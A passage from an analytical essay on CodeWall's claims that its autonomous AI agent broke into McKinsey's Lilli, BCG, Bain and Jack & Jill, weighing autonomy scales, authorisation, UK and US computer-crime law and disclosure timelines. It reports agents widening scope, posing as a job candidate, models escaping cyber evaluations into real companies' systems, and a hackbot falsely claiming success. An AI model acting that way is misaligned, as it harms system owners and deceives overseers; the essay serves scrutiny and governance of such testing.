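For BCG, CodeWall gave the agent data on how people had responded to the McKinsey post and asked who was likely to have the same problems. The agent proposed BCG, and the staff accepted. For Bain, the idea came from the staff, and CodeWall writes that "our agent agreed". A language model's agreement with an idea its operator has just suggested is weak evidence of independent judgement. There was also little time for the idea to form, since the agent began work on BCG and Bain on the same day, 12 March. The sequence is still possible, because the agent found BCG's open endpoint that day.

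CodeWall was already a customer of Jack & Jill. It writes only that "we pointed" the agent at the company, and doesn't credit the agent with choosing the target.

### Limits, steering, checking and writing

CodeWall says it ran the BCG and Bain tests under the firms' disclosure guidelines, and that in all three consulting cases it kept access to the minimum needed. It doesn't say how it enforced that limit. It may have used an instruction in the agent's prompt, a separate program that blocked forbidden requests, or a person watching the screen. A model can misread or ignore an instruction, so OWASP requires even the lowest tier of APTS platforms to enforce the list of permitted actions outside the model. Whether the guidelines permitted the tests is a separate, legal question.

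CodeWall makes its boldest claim about the agent's independence in the Jack & Jill case, where it says the agent started the voice conversation "entirely on its own with zero prompting". It says the agent began by posing as a job candidate and changed its approach as the conversation went on. It may well be true that nobody suggested a conversation, but the agent did have instructions, because CodeWall had sent it to attack the platform. The agent also needed speech software, or permission to obtain some.

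CodeWall's timeline dates the voice findings to 1 March, four days before the confirmed account takeover, but its introduction places the conversation last. A person could have restarted or redirected the agent during those four days.

In the McKinsey post, CodeWall quotes two lines from the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. One is "WOW!", written when the first employee identifier appeared. The quotes suggest that CodeWall kept at least part of the agent's working record, but two lines chosen by the seller can't show that nobody gave the agent input between them.

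Less is public about who checked the findings. CodeWall says on its home page that it validates every finding "through real exploitation", which does not specify whether a person reviews the result. People took part in the writing, since Price wrote parts of the McKinsey post and staff at McKinsey and BCG reviewed drafts. CodeWall credits a diagram in the Bain post to a separate "reporting agent".

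### Scales of autonomy

Two standards introduced earlier, APAS and APTS, make these distinctions more precise. The Cloud Security Alliance's APAS has three scales, which cover who leads the test, how people and agents share the work, and what kind of help people give. OWASP's APTS has one scale.

| Scale | Level | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| APAS, execution | X1 | Lead the test, with the agent assisting |
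| | X2 | May steer the agent, add analysis or shape the report while the agent leads |
| | X3 | Intervene only for safety or administrative reasons, or review the work afterwards |
| APAS, collaboration | C1 | Remain the main operators |
| | C2 | Pass work back and forth with the agent |
| | C3 | Step in only at defined points or for safety |
| | C4 | Take no part until the work is complete, apart from oversight |
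| APAS, assistance | H0 | Give no help that affects the test or report |
| | H1 | Give administrative or safety help only |
| | H2 | Give analytical help, such as guidance on an exploit or editing the report |
| APTS | L1, assisted | Direct every action |
| | L2, supervised | Approve the move from one phase to the next |
| | L3, semi-autonomous | Set boundaries in advance, within which the agent completes whole attacks |
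| | L4, autonomous | Review periodically while the agent finds targets and runs campaigns |

Under APAS, the execution and collaboration classes must be compatible. X1 can be paired only with C1, and X3 only with C3 or C4. If the way of working changes during a test, the evaluator records the least autonomous class that the tester materially used. A single human hint that changed the agent's strategy would therefore rule out X3 for that run, even if the agent did everything else.

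The APTS descriptions follow *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), an unsigned commentary, and are consistent with the titles of OWASP's requirements. The commentary objects that the four levels assume a single decision-maker, but newer systems divide the work among several agents that may have different amounts of freedom. CodeWall's posts mention a research agent and a reporting agent, so the objection may apply to its system.

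Other scales define the top level differently. Securify's *COAST* has six levels, CL0 to CL5, based on who decides the next step and what triggers human involvement. At CL5, a person sets the goal and scope beforehand and approves nothing afterwards. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) also proposes six levels, but reserves the highest for systems that can set their own goals. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, thinks no company should deploy such a system today.

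If nobody approved any action during the attack on Lilli, the run would rate CL5, the top of the COAST scale. It would rate only L3 under APTS, because people approved the target. On Reavis's scale it would probably be level 3, which is for an AI that makes its own decisions within set boundaries. Readers therefore can't tell what "fully autonomous" means unless the vendor names the scale.

Securify also separates a tool's capability level, the most autonomy it can exercise, from its operational level, the autonomy it had in a particular test. A vendor can properly advertise the capability level, but a published account of a break-in needs to state the operational level. CodeWall's description of its product as autonomous doesn't do that.

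### Classifying the Lilli run

Like the APAS finding states, the classes can serve here only as descriptions. They fit the public record as follows.

| Part of the test | Who did it, on the public record | Classification | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A model proposed it under Price's criteria; CodeWall approved it | L3 rather than L4 | The prompt and the full list of suggestions |
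| Limits | CodeWall, citing McKinsey's policy; the means of enforcement is unknown | Unclear | The agent's instructions and any record of blocked requests |
| Attack | The agent, on CodeWall's word | X3 with C3 or C4; X2 with C2 if staff repeatedly steered it | The complete session record, including messages from staff |
| Checking | Unknown | H0 or H1 if nobody helped with analysis; otherwise H2 | A dated record of each check and who made it |
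| Report | A model and Price, with changes by McKinsey's staff | H2 | The successive drafts |

It is plausible that the agent led the attack. These systems are good at sending a request, reading the error message and adjusting the next request, and fifteen rounds is not many. The stronger claim, X3, is supported only by CodeWall's own statement. X3 excludes analytical help only during the test, so editing the post afterwards does not contradict it. However, APAS forbids vendors to market a platform as "agent-only" if the relevant runs relied on undisclosed human review or on people reshaping the analysis afterwards. Price has disclosed the editing, though not in the McKinsey post. Whether the editing counted as reshaping depends on what he and McKinsey changed.

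The case for rating CodeWall's agent L4 is that it worked on several companies at once. It started on McKinsey and Jack & Jill on 28 February, and on BCG and Bain two weeks later. That resembles a campaign, but staff approved or chose each company, whereas an L4 system could have added the next one without asking.

The session record is the most important evidence. For its higher grades, the Cloud Security Alliance requires an "Agent Execution Record" that lists every tool use, context input, delegated task and human intervention. As with other evidence, the agent can't have sole control of this log. The alliance also warns against treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened, so a transcript without staff messages shows that nobody steered the agent only if the system would have recorded such messages. OWASP asks for logs of decision points and reasoning even at APTS's lowest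 tier, so asking a vendor for a session record is a modest request.

McKinsey's server logs can't replace that record. They might show requests arriving faster than a person could type, which would suggest that a program sent them, but a person could still have told the program what to try next.

### Autonomy and quality

Autonomy measures how few decisions people made. A test's quality depends on how much of the target the tester examined and whether the findings are true, and human involvement often improves both. Under APAS, a less autonomous system can earn a higher grade than a more autonomous one. Securify notes that a skilled person using simple automation may find critical flaws that a CL5 system misses.

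Human review can catch an agent's mistakes. For example, a person looking at the screen would have caught ARTEMIS's false login. XBOW had people review its agent's reports before sending them to bounty programmes, so its ranking reflects the reviewers' work too. Without the reviewers, XBOW's system would have rated higher on every autonomy scale, but its reports would probably have been worse.

*we built a hackbot* (2026) describes a similar problem with another hacking bot. Its builders gave it a long file of instructions on what to prioritise and how to behave, but it would still spend twenty minutes on a target and claim success, having barely hacked anything. So they streamed its whole session to a chat channel, where they could see every command, request and conclusion. They came to value these logs more than the bot's findings. A short running time can therefore mean that an agent is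 quick or that it gave up early.

Autonomy matters for deciding who deserves the credit. If a skilled tester steered the attack on Lilli, a customer who buys the agent without the tester can't expect the same result. Autonomy also affects how far the threat can spread. A criminal could run an agent that needs no help against a thousand companies at once, while one that needs an expert is limited by the expert's time. CodeWall's warning about future attackers therefore depends heavily on its autonomy claim, but its finding at McKinsey doesn't, since an open endpoint with an SQL injection flaw is just as dangerous if a person found it.

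### What two hours and $20 leave out

CodeWall doesn't say when the two hours at McKinsey began, and the $20 covers only model usage. Neither figure includes the work of choosing the target, checking 27 findings, preparing evidence for McKinsey, confirming the repair, writing the post, or building the agent, which drew on Price's earlier work as a cybersecurity consultant.

Some of that work can be demanding. *Claude + Humans vs nginx*, the security company Calif's account of a flaw in a widely used web server, describes what people still do after a model has found the bug. It covers, among other things, what separates a crash from a usable exploit. The flaw was real, but it affected only servers with an unusual configuration. A report saying only that a model found a serious bug would omit that limit.

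The 18 minutes at Bain measures even less, because it ends at the login. CodeWall also says its agent "learns from every engagement" and already knew what to look for. If so, the tests of McKinsey and BCG were partly preparation for Bain, and the 18 minutes excludes them. Under APAS, a vendor must have a system re-evaluated if accumulated memory materially changes its decisions, so the agent that attacked Bain might not count as the same system that attacked McKinsey.

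CodeWall has also not published how many attempts failed, at McKinsey or elsewhere. If every attempt cost $20 and one in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost $2,000 in model usage, still below the $2,500 at the bottom of the usual range for a thorough human test. Failed runs alone would therefore probably not erase the price advantage unless they cost much more than successful ones, which might happen if an agent that finds nothing keeps running until someone stops it.

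Staff time could erase the agent's cost advantage much faster. At an assumed $100 an hour, 25 hours of preparation and checking would add $2,500 to the cost of running the agent. A company that runs the same agent against many targets can spread the preparation across them, but each new finding still needs checking. The human test also covers an agreed scope and should report which parts withstood attack, whereas the $20 in the McKinsey case paid for finding a way in.

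## Who authorised the test

CodeWall decided to use its agent to attack four companies' systems, but only a system's owner can authorise an outsider to do so. CodeWall had no publicly known testing contract with any of the four. Without a contract, the tests were authorised only if the companies had already published something that allowed them.

### Contract, policy or neither

A contract sets the scope of the test beforehand and names a contact on each side in case something goes wrong. If the tester finds an address that might belong to another company, they can ask before touching it. CodeWall presumably works this way for paying customers such as Axos Financial.

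With a disclosure policy, the owner has to set the limits for testers it doesn't know, and the testers have to read them. HackerOne hosts many of these policies, but under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, each company publishes its own scope, requirements and conditions. A tester therefore can't tell from a company's presence on HackerOne which of its systems are open to testing.

Without a contract or a policy, the tester depends on the owner's goodwill after the test. A grateful company is unlikely to sue, but its thanks do not mean that it authorised the test beforehand.

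| | Contract | Published policy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the owner has agreed to | A named tester | Anyone who keeps to the terms | Nobody |
| Who sets the scope | Both sides, before the test | The owner alone, in advance | Nobody |
| What protects the tester | The contract, within its scope | Safe harbour, if the owner offers it and the tester meets its conditions | The restraint of the owner and of prosecutors |
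| CodeWall's published tests | None | McKinsey and BCG, on CodeWall's account | Jack & Jill and Bain, unless they had policies that CodeWall did not name |

### How much a policy permits

Some companies publish a policy only as a way to receive reports. The British security company NCC Group states that its *Vulnerability disclosure policy* is "not an invitation to actively scan" its systems, and it forbids automated scanners because its staff would have to investigate the alarms they set off. The delivery company DoorDash also bans automated scanners in its HackerOne programme. It tells researchers to report a flaw as soon as they find it and not to try to make it more severe, unless they are combining it with another flaw to show impact. The programme excludes third-party services.

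The publisher McGraw Hill comes closer to giving permission. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* treats research that follows the policy as lawful and waives, to a limited extent, the terms of use that would forbid it. The company asks researchers to check with it before going further if they are unsure whether their work is covered.

Explicit invitations to test seem to be rare among the largest companies. An unsigned June 2026 survey of the Fortune 100 (diostatus, 2026) rated only one company as explicitly inviting testing. The count is rough because only 22 of the 100 ratings were based directly on the text of company policies. Still, it suggests a problem with how CodeWall found McKinsey as a target. Price asked a model for prominent organisations with public disclosure guidelines, but many such companies have published little more than an address for reports.

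Most policies also predate autonomous agents, so it is often unclear whether a ban on automated scanners covers them. Unlike a scanner, an agent chooses its requests as it goes, but it can also work very fast and run a scanner as one of its tools. A company that bans scanners to protect its servers and security staff would probably object to agents too.

### BCG's terms

In its *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use*, BCG promises not to sue researchers, or complain to law enforcement, for "accessing our systems without authorization" to identify a flaw, provided they comply with all of the terms. BCG still treats the access as unauthorised, so this protection is weaker than the explicit authorisation that Price says he had from McKinsey.

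Under the promise's conditions, researchers must stop testing and report as soon as they have identified the vulnerability. They may not access any third party's systems, content or data. They must also declare that they have not accessed the personal data of BCG's customers or users, and that they have deleted any they acquired by accident.

CodeWall notified BCG on the day its agent found the open endpoint, which suggests it tried to respect the first condition. However, it also reported the size of several categories of data, the permissions of the account behind the endpoint, a link to a deleted storage area, and 399 employees matched to their cases, so the agent must have continued for some time after finding the endpoint. CodeWall could argue that fully identifying a flaw includes learning its extent, but the clause reads more naturally as an instruction to stop once the tester knows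 the flaw is there.

The condition on third parties is a bigger problem. If the data BCG licensed from suppliers still counts as third-party data, the promise did not cover access to most of what CodeWall described.

The encryption key on BCG's page dates from September 2026, so BCG has edited the page since the March test. The terms may have been looser then. The current version rules out any agency relationship between BCG and the researcher, so a tester who relied on it could hardly claim to be BCG's agent under US state breach laws.

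### The dispute over Lilli

Price told The Stack that CodeWall had followed McKinsey's responsible disclosure policy, which "in our view" counted as explicit authorisation to test within the firm's guidelines. He also said that CodeWall had asked for safe harbour when it reported the flaw. The request may have been a formality, since lawyers often ask for a written promise even when a published policy already contains it, but CodeWall would have had less reason to ask if it had been certain that the policy covered it.

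In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Kiledjian objects that neither CodeWall nor independent reporters have confirmed that Lilli's production system was in scope. He adds that a disclosure policy "is not blanket authorization to enumerate a production database", meaning to list its contents. The first objection would be resolved if McKinsey's policy listed Lilli's address, but the second could still stand, because a company may invite people to find flaws without inviting them to explore what those flaws expose.

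DHInsights updated its article on 16 April to say that the hack was part of McKinsey's disclosure programme on HackerOne, and that the programme invites ethical hackers to probe "designated McKinsey systems". It gave no source and did not say whether McKinsey had designated Lilli, so the update repeats CodeWall's position but does not settle the point Kiledjian raised.

McKinsey has not said clearly whether it authorised the test. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) calls the tester "a security researcher", a friendly description, but also refers to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party". The word "other" implies that the researcher was unauthorised too. McKinsey may not have chosen that wording carefully. But if it had regarded the test as part of its own programme, saying so would have made the incident look better for the firm.

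The text of the policy would settle most of this, but none of these sources quotes what it says about scope. A reader would need to know whether it covers Lilli, whether it allows automated tools, and when a tester must stop. CodeWall reports that, besides its agent, it ran the ZAP scanner against Lilli, and a ban like DoorDash's would have forbidden the scanner. It also reports that after finding the first employee identifier, the agent went on to see the scale of the database and wrote "This is devastating". Under a rule like BCG's, the agent should have stopped at the identifier at the latest.

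CodeWall promises minimal access, but that includes whatever it needed to "determine the scope and impact" of each flaw, which can require much more access than confirming that the flaw exists. Some policies allow testers to go that far and others do not, so the promise does not show that a test stayed within its authorisation.

Price's best argument is how McKinsey responded. Its security chief asked CodeWall for evidence, its staff reviewed the post, and no lawsuit is known. A company that believed a criminal had attacked it would probably have behaved differently. But this shows only that McKinsey accepted the report, which a company can do for practical reasons without having authorised the test.

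### Bain and Jack & Jill

The other two tests have a weaker claim to authorisation. CodeWall says it released its agent on Bain "under responsible disclosure guidelines", but doesn't name a policy or say whose guidelines they were. The agent mapped further routes into Bain's systems, which would probably have broken a rule like BCG's. It began on 12 March and, according to CodeWall, "quickly" found critical flaws. CodeWall wrote to Bain on 17 March.

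CodeWall cites no disclosure policy in its post on Jack & Jill. Two podcast hosts pressed Price about this in an interview that one of them, Sowash, published in March as *Hacking Jack & Jill*. Price confirmed that he had not contacted the company before the test. He said that "a lot of these companies" have disclosure policies inviting ethical hackers, but did not say that Jack & Jill had one. When the other host, Joel Cheesman, suggested that he had had an "unofficial invite", Price replied, "I guess you could call it that". On that evidence, nobody at Jack & Jill had agreed to the test.

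Price also told the hosts that CodeWall's agent accessed other organisations' recruitment data, and that "we could see" job applicants and their conversations with the AI. CodeWall's post describes a demonstration only on its own account, so Price may have been describing what the flaws made possible. If he meant it literally, the test also involved the data of Jack & Jill's clients and their applicants, whose permission CodeWall does not claim to have sought.

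### The law in the United States

The main US law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The law does not define "without authorization", and courts have disagreed for decades about what the phrase covers.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, the question is whether a person may enter a particular part of a computer, not why they entered it. The justices did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates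 or whether contracts and policies can too.

This ruling helps people who already have legitimate access more than it helps outsiders, and its effect on CodeWall would probably differ between the cases. BCG's endpoint had no login, so CodeWall could argue that there was no gate. A federal appeals court took a similar view of public web pages in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), although it was ruling on a preliminary order. A prosecutor could answer that a public profile is meant for visitors, while a tool that runs queries on an internal database plainly is not. McKinsey's endpoint was also open, but the agent altered its requests until the database returned data the endpoint was not designed to give out, which looks more like getting round a gate. The Bain case is the clearest, because the agent logged in with a password that Bain had not given to CodeWall.

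In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. The department warned that calling something research does not protect a person acting in bad faith, such as someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owners.

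Nobody has accused CodeWall of extortion. But Price told the podcast hosts that the Jack & Jill test was part of CodeWall's marketing, and because the department's wording includes "solely", it does not clearly protect a test done partly for publicity. Security researchers often publish findings to win business, and a prosecutor would be unlikely to treat that alone as bad faith.

The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, who can change it, and gives defendants no enforceable rights. It does not affect state law or private lawsuits. One ground on which a company can sue an intruder under the Act is a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and responding. McKinsey's outside forensic investigation alone probably cost more than that. The owner's promise not to sue may therefore protect a tester more than the department's policy does, but it does not bind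 prosecutors or the owner's suppliers and clients.

### The law in the United Kingdom

CodeWall is a London startup, so its staff also have to consider the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Raywood (2019), in *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums*, traces the Act to a case in which two men got into BT's Prestel information service, including the Duke of Edinburgh's message box, with a login they had watched someone type at a trade show. The House of Lords upheld their acquittal because the forgery law prosecutors used did not cover what they had done, and Parliament passed the new Act two years later. The agent logged in at Bain with a password the company had carelessly exposed, which is similar to the conduct that prompted the law.

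A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from someone who does. The consent must cover the specific kind of access, so permission to read data would not cover changing it. The law also applies to someone in Britain who breaks into a computer abroad.

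The Act has no general defence for good intentions. Raywood mentions Daniel Cuthbert, a security practitioner convicted under it. Cuthbert had donated through a tsunami appeal's website, suspected that the site was fraudulent and sent it a few probing requests.

Price's belief that he had permission might matter more than his motives, because prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the access was unauthorised. If he honestly believed that McKinsey's policy covered Lilli, a prosecution could fail even if he was wrong. The argument is much weaker for Jack & Jill, where he could point only to an "unofficial invite". Letting an agent choose the target would not help him either, because the Act does not require the intent to be directed at any particular computer. A person who tells an agent to find and break into suitable companies can commit the offence without knowing which one it will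 pick.

Even the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for computer crime, has not removed the legal risk for researchers. When it opened a vulnerability reporting programme on HackerOne, it told them not to "break any applicable law or regulations", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Researchers who follow the programme's instructions could still worry that the Computer Misuse Act makes the research itself a crime.

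Ministers promised in December 2025 to create a defence for researchers. In February 2026 two MPs proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, one of which covered the merits of a tightly defined defence. The MPs withdrew the amendments after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported that in May the government instead announced reform of the Computer Misuse Act as part of a National Security Bill. The Record noted that ministers had yet to publish a draft.

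Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that the proposed defence was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped and covered only scanning for known vulnerabilities. *The Computer Misuse Act fix that isn't*, a summary of the proposal by the consultancy Steelwise, lists further limits. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people hold its highest level, in an industry of roughly 70,000. They would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, and they could not delegate the work to a colleague, an automated scanner or an AI assistant.

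CodeWall's tests would have failed almost every condition. The agent did the work, the flaw at McKinsey was not already known, and the agent went on to explore the database. By August, Parliament had passed the *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026). Its title suggests a narrower law than the one the government announced in May, so it may not include the computer crime reforms.

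Portugal has gone further with a 2025 decree that protects good-faith research even when the owner has not given explicit permission, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, do no harm, and delete any data within 10 days of the repair. CodeWall would come much closer to meeting these conditions. It reported most of its findings within days and says it disrupted nothing, but it doesn't mention deleting data in any of its posts, and it would have to explain its marketing purpose.

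### When an agent picks or widens its targets

A contract or policy is of little use if the agent doesn't keep to it. Human testers can exceed their scope too, but an agent can quickly find thousands of addresses, as CodeWall's did at BCG, and start testing them before anyone has checked who owns them. Suppliers usually own some parts of a company's systems, and the company may not be able to authorise tests of those parts.

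Kiledjian argues that autonomous target selection raises serious questions about operator control, authorisation and liability. The Cloud Security Alliance's APAS, one of two new testing standards that address different parts of the problem, requires the vendor to declare who authorised the test. If CodeWall had made such a declaration for Lilli, an evaluator could have asked which clause of McKinsey's policy it relied on, and the dispute would have come up before anyone graded the findings. The declaration cannot stop an agent from exceeding its authorisation, but an evaluator can compare it with the agent's logs.

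OWASP's APTS requires the vendor to enforce the limits outside the model while the agent works. If the agent finds a promising new address, a separate program should refuse requests to it until someone with authority adds it to the list. An agent could still suggest targets, as CodeWall's did with BCG, but it could not access them without that approval.

A vendor can apply the same rule to changes of method. CodeWall presents its agent's unprompted voice conversation at Jack & Jill as ingenuity, but the agent was also widening a test that Jack & Jill had not agreed to. Under APTS, the operator would have had to decide beforehand whether to allow voice conversations.

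Enforcement can also fail, as dos Santos found with his own tool. A vendor therefore needs to test the boundary, for example by giving the agent a tempting address outside its list and checking that no request reaches that address.

### When models left their tests

In 2026 several AI laboratories learned that their models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations measure how dangerous a model's skills could be by giving it exercises such as breaking into a practice network. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a briefing for data centre operators, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed autonomous attacks by their models.

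Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into outside systems. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people's programs could have downloaded it.

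Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, even though they had received false information, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

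The laboratories had authority over their own practice machines, but they could not consent on behalf of the companies whose systems their models reached. Neither calling the exercise a simulation nor wanting to make AI safer gave the evaluators permission to access those systems. The affected companies still had to find out what the models had done. WorkOS was in the same position when a researcher's agent left its benchmark environment and took customer data.

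In these incidents, the laboratories' staff did not mean to send their models into real companies, whereas CodeWall's staff deliberately sent their agent against companies they had approved. Under the UK Act, staff who did not know that a model could reach outside systems would probably lack the knowledge that the basic offence requires. CodeWall can't rely on that argument and has to show that the owners consented, or at least that it honestly believed they had.

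The incidents are also evidence against relying on a model to recognise the limits of its permission. A careful human tester who saw signs that a practice target was a real company would stop and call the client. Anthropic's models encountered such signs and continued. CodeWall may have given its agent clearer instructions, and it at least knew that its targets were real. But it has not said whether anything besides those instructions would have stopped the agent from going beyond what a company's policy allowed. In Anthropic's tests, a network with no route to the internet would have kept the models inside the exercise, whether or not they recognised that a target was real.

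## When and how the findings are published

CodeWall told the three consulting firms privately about the security flaws it had found, waited for the repairs and then published its findings. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure. The best-known rules for it cover software that many people install, and they need some adjustment for a platform like Lilli, which runs only on its owner's systems.

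### The usual sequence

In coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it. The recipient acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw exists and repairs it. The two sides then agree on a publication date, so that others can protect themselves and learn from the mistake. If the recipient is slow or unwilling, many finders publish anyway once a deadline has passed.

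The main international standard is ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), which covers how vendors should receive reports and publish information about repairs. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, *Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers the steps from verifying a report to releasing the fix. ISO/IEC 29147 does not prescribe a number of days, because ISO considers it impossible to set one process for every case. A company's disclosure policy must give a contact mechanism and should cover publication, but a timeline is optional. BCG's current terms, for example, set no publication date.

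ISO defines a vendor as whoever is responsible for fixing a flaw, including a service provider, so McKinsey counts as the vendor of Lilli. CodeWall is a "reporter", and ISO sets no special requirements for that role. That may change under a revision of the disclosure standard that ISO registered in October 2025. The draft scope in ISO's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes* covers anyone who practises vulnerability disclosure. A similar revision of the companion standard, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, finished a comment period in February 2026.

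Other organisations do set deadlines. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between people who find security flaws and the vendors, publishes flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw and later if the flaw is unusually hard to fix. CERT/CC tells vendors its plans before publishing and negotiates other dates when necessary.

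Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the release. It may add 14 days when a fix is nearly ready, and allows only seven days when attackers are exploiting the flaw. According to the team's policy (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025), its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. With deadlines, vendors fixed 95.5% of the reported flaws in time.

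In July 2025 Google Project Zero also began a trial in which it publishes the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details (Willis, 2025). It was still adding to the public list, *Reporting Transparency*, in November 2026.

HackerOne, which hosts McKinsey's disclosure policy, gives the owner more control. Its current standards date from July 2026, after CodeWall's tests. By default, a report on a repaired flaw becomes public within 30 days unless either side objects. A company can instead require its own approval or rule out publication. If a company that requires approval ignores a request for 180 days despite regular reminders, HackerOne lets the researcher publish, unless the company's policy forbids it. It is unclear whether any such rule applied to CodeWall, which may not have reported through HackerOne.

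### When only one company has to install the fix

A repair to a phone's software protects nobody until people install it. Tim Willis of Project Zero makes this point in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, and it is why Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix before publishing details. McKinsey runs Lilli itself, so it protected every user when it closed the endpoints. In the terms of CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell*, McKinsey was both the vendor, which maintains the product, and the deployer, which applies the repair, so there was no reason to wait for anyone else to install a fix. According to CERT/CC's *Why This Guide*, providers of hosted software can often make repairs quickly, though many websites still can't.

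The case for publishing quickly is also weaker. Owners of a vulnerable phone need a public warning to know that an update matters, but nobody outside McKinsey had anything to install. McKinsey's staff and clients had the strongest interest in knowing about the flaw, and McKinsey could tell them directly. A public post mainly helps other companies that may have made the same mistake, and helps CodeWall find customers.

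A post about one company can also help attackers find others with similar flaws. CodeWall guessed from the McKinsey case that BCG and Bain might have such flaws, and a criminal who read the McKinsey post could have done the same. By CodeWall's account, BCG's endpoint stayed open until five days after that post, and Bain finished its repairs ten days after it. CodeWall had no proof of the flaws at BCG and Bain when it published the McKinsey post, but the risk was foreseeable. It held back its BCG post until Bain had finished its repairs.

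Project Zero's early announcements would also be a poor fit for a private platform. The team argues that naming a large product doesn't help attackers much, because all complex software has flaws. Naming one company's internal tool while it was still open to the internet would narrow attackers' search much more. CodeWall published nothing about any of the three firms until it considered their flaws fixed.

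### The three timelines

The dates below come from CodeWall's own posts on McKinsey, BCG and Bain, and all fall in 2026.

| | McKinsey | BCG | Bain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing began | 28 February | 12 March | 12 March |
| CodeWall's first report | 1 March | 12 March | 17 March |
| The firm's acknowledgement | 2 March | 14 March | 18 March |
| Repair complete | 2 March | 14 March | 19 March |
| Publication | 9 March | 31 March | 13 April |
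| First report to publication | 8 days | 19 days | 27 days |
| Repair to publication | 7 days | 17 days | 25 days |

All three firms finished their repairs within two days of the first report, so it is misleading to compare these intervals with the longer deadlines of CERT/CC (45 days) and Project Zero (90 days), which are how long a vendor has before the finder publishes without a fix. The time between repair and publication matters more, and it grew from one case to the next, which gave the later firms more time to investigate. CodeWall doesn't explain the increase, though BCG spent a week reviewing drafts.

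CodeWall's delay in reporting to Bain is harder to justify. Its agent found critical flaws quickly, but CodeWall did not write to Bain until five days after testing began, and Bain's password stayed public in the meantime. That period included a weekend, and CodeWall was also dealing with BCG, but it had notified BCG on the day it found the open endpoint. Its first email to Bain contained only a high-level summary, so it could have sent a short warning about the password on the first day and the rest later. Bain changed the password within a day of the warning, before it had received the full evidence.

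Some policies would have required that early warning. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US foreign aid agency, requires researchers to stop testing and notify it immediately if they find exposed non-public data. CodeWall has not published the terms it followed at Bain, so it isn't clear whether the delay broke any rule.

### A repair and an investigation

Kiledjian objects to the nine days between discovery and publication in the McKinsey case because a company can repair a flaw quickly without having finished its investigation. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, he writes that a company also has to complete a forensic review, look for variants of the flaw, and confirm that nobody else had exploited it earlier.

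Publishing before that work is finished carries some risk. CodeWall's post explained that the flaw was in how field names were handled, so attackers could have tried the same approach on McKinsey's other systems. An earlier intruder might also have learned that investigators were looking and tried to remove traces. There is no evidence that either happened. But FStech reported that work on Lilli continued after the post, and if that meant repairs beyond the original flaw, Kiledjian's worry about variants was justified.

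McKinsey had closed the known flaws a week before publication, and Price told The Stack that the two sides had agreed on the date. A company that needed longer could have asked for more time. But McKinsey has not publicly confirmed the agreement, and a company may accept a date it would not have chosen if it expects the startup to publish anyway.

McKinsey announced its forensic finding two days after CodeWall's post. The investigators may have been almost finished when the post appeared, or the publicity may have hurried the announcement.

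On balance, the publication date was reasonable for disclosing the flaw, because a delay would not have protected any users from it, but it was too early for a full account of the incident. CodeWall could have reduced that problem by saying what stage McKinsey's investigation had reached and adding the result later. CERT/CC publishes vendors' statements alongside its own notices, even when the vendors disagree with its assessment. CodeWall's post about McKinsey does not include McKinsey's forensic finding.

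### Letting the target read the draft

McKinsey and BCG reviewed drafts of the posts about them, but CodeWall's Bain post does not mention a review. Sharing a draft is sensible because the system's owner may know that a table holds test data, or that a detail in the draft would expose a system it has not yet secured.

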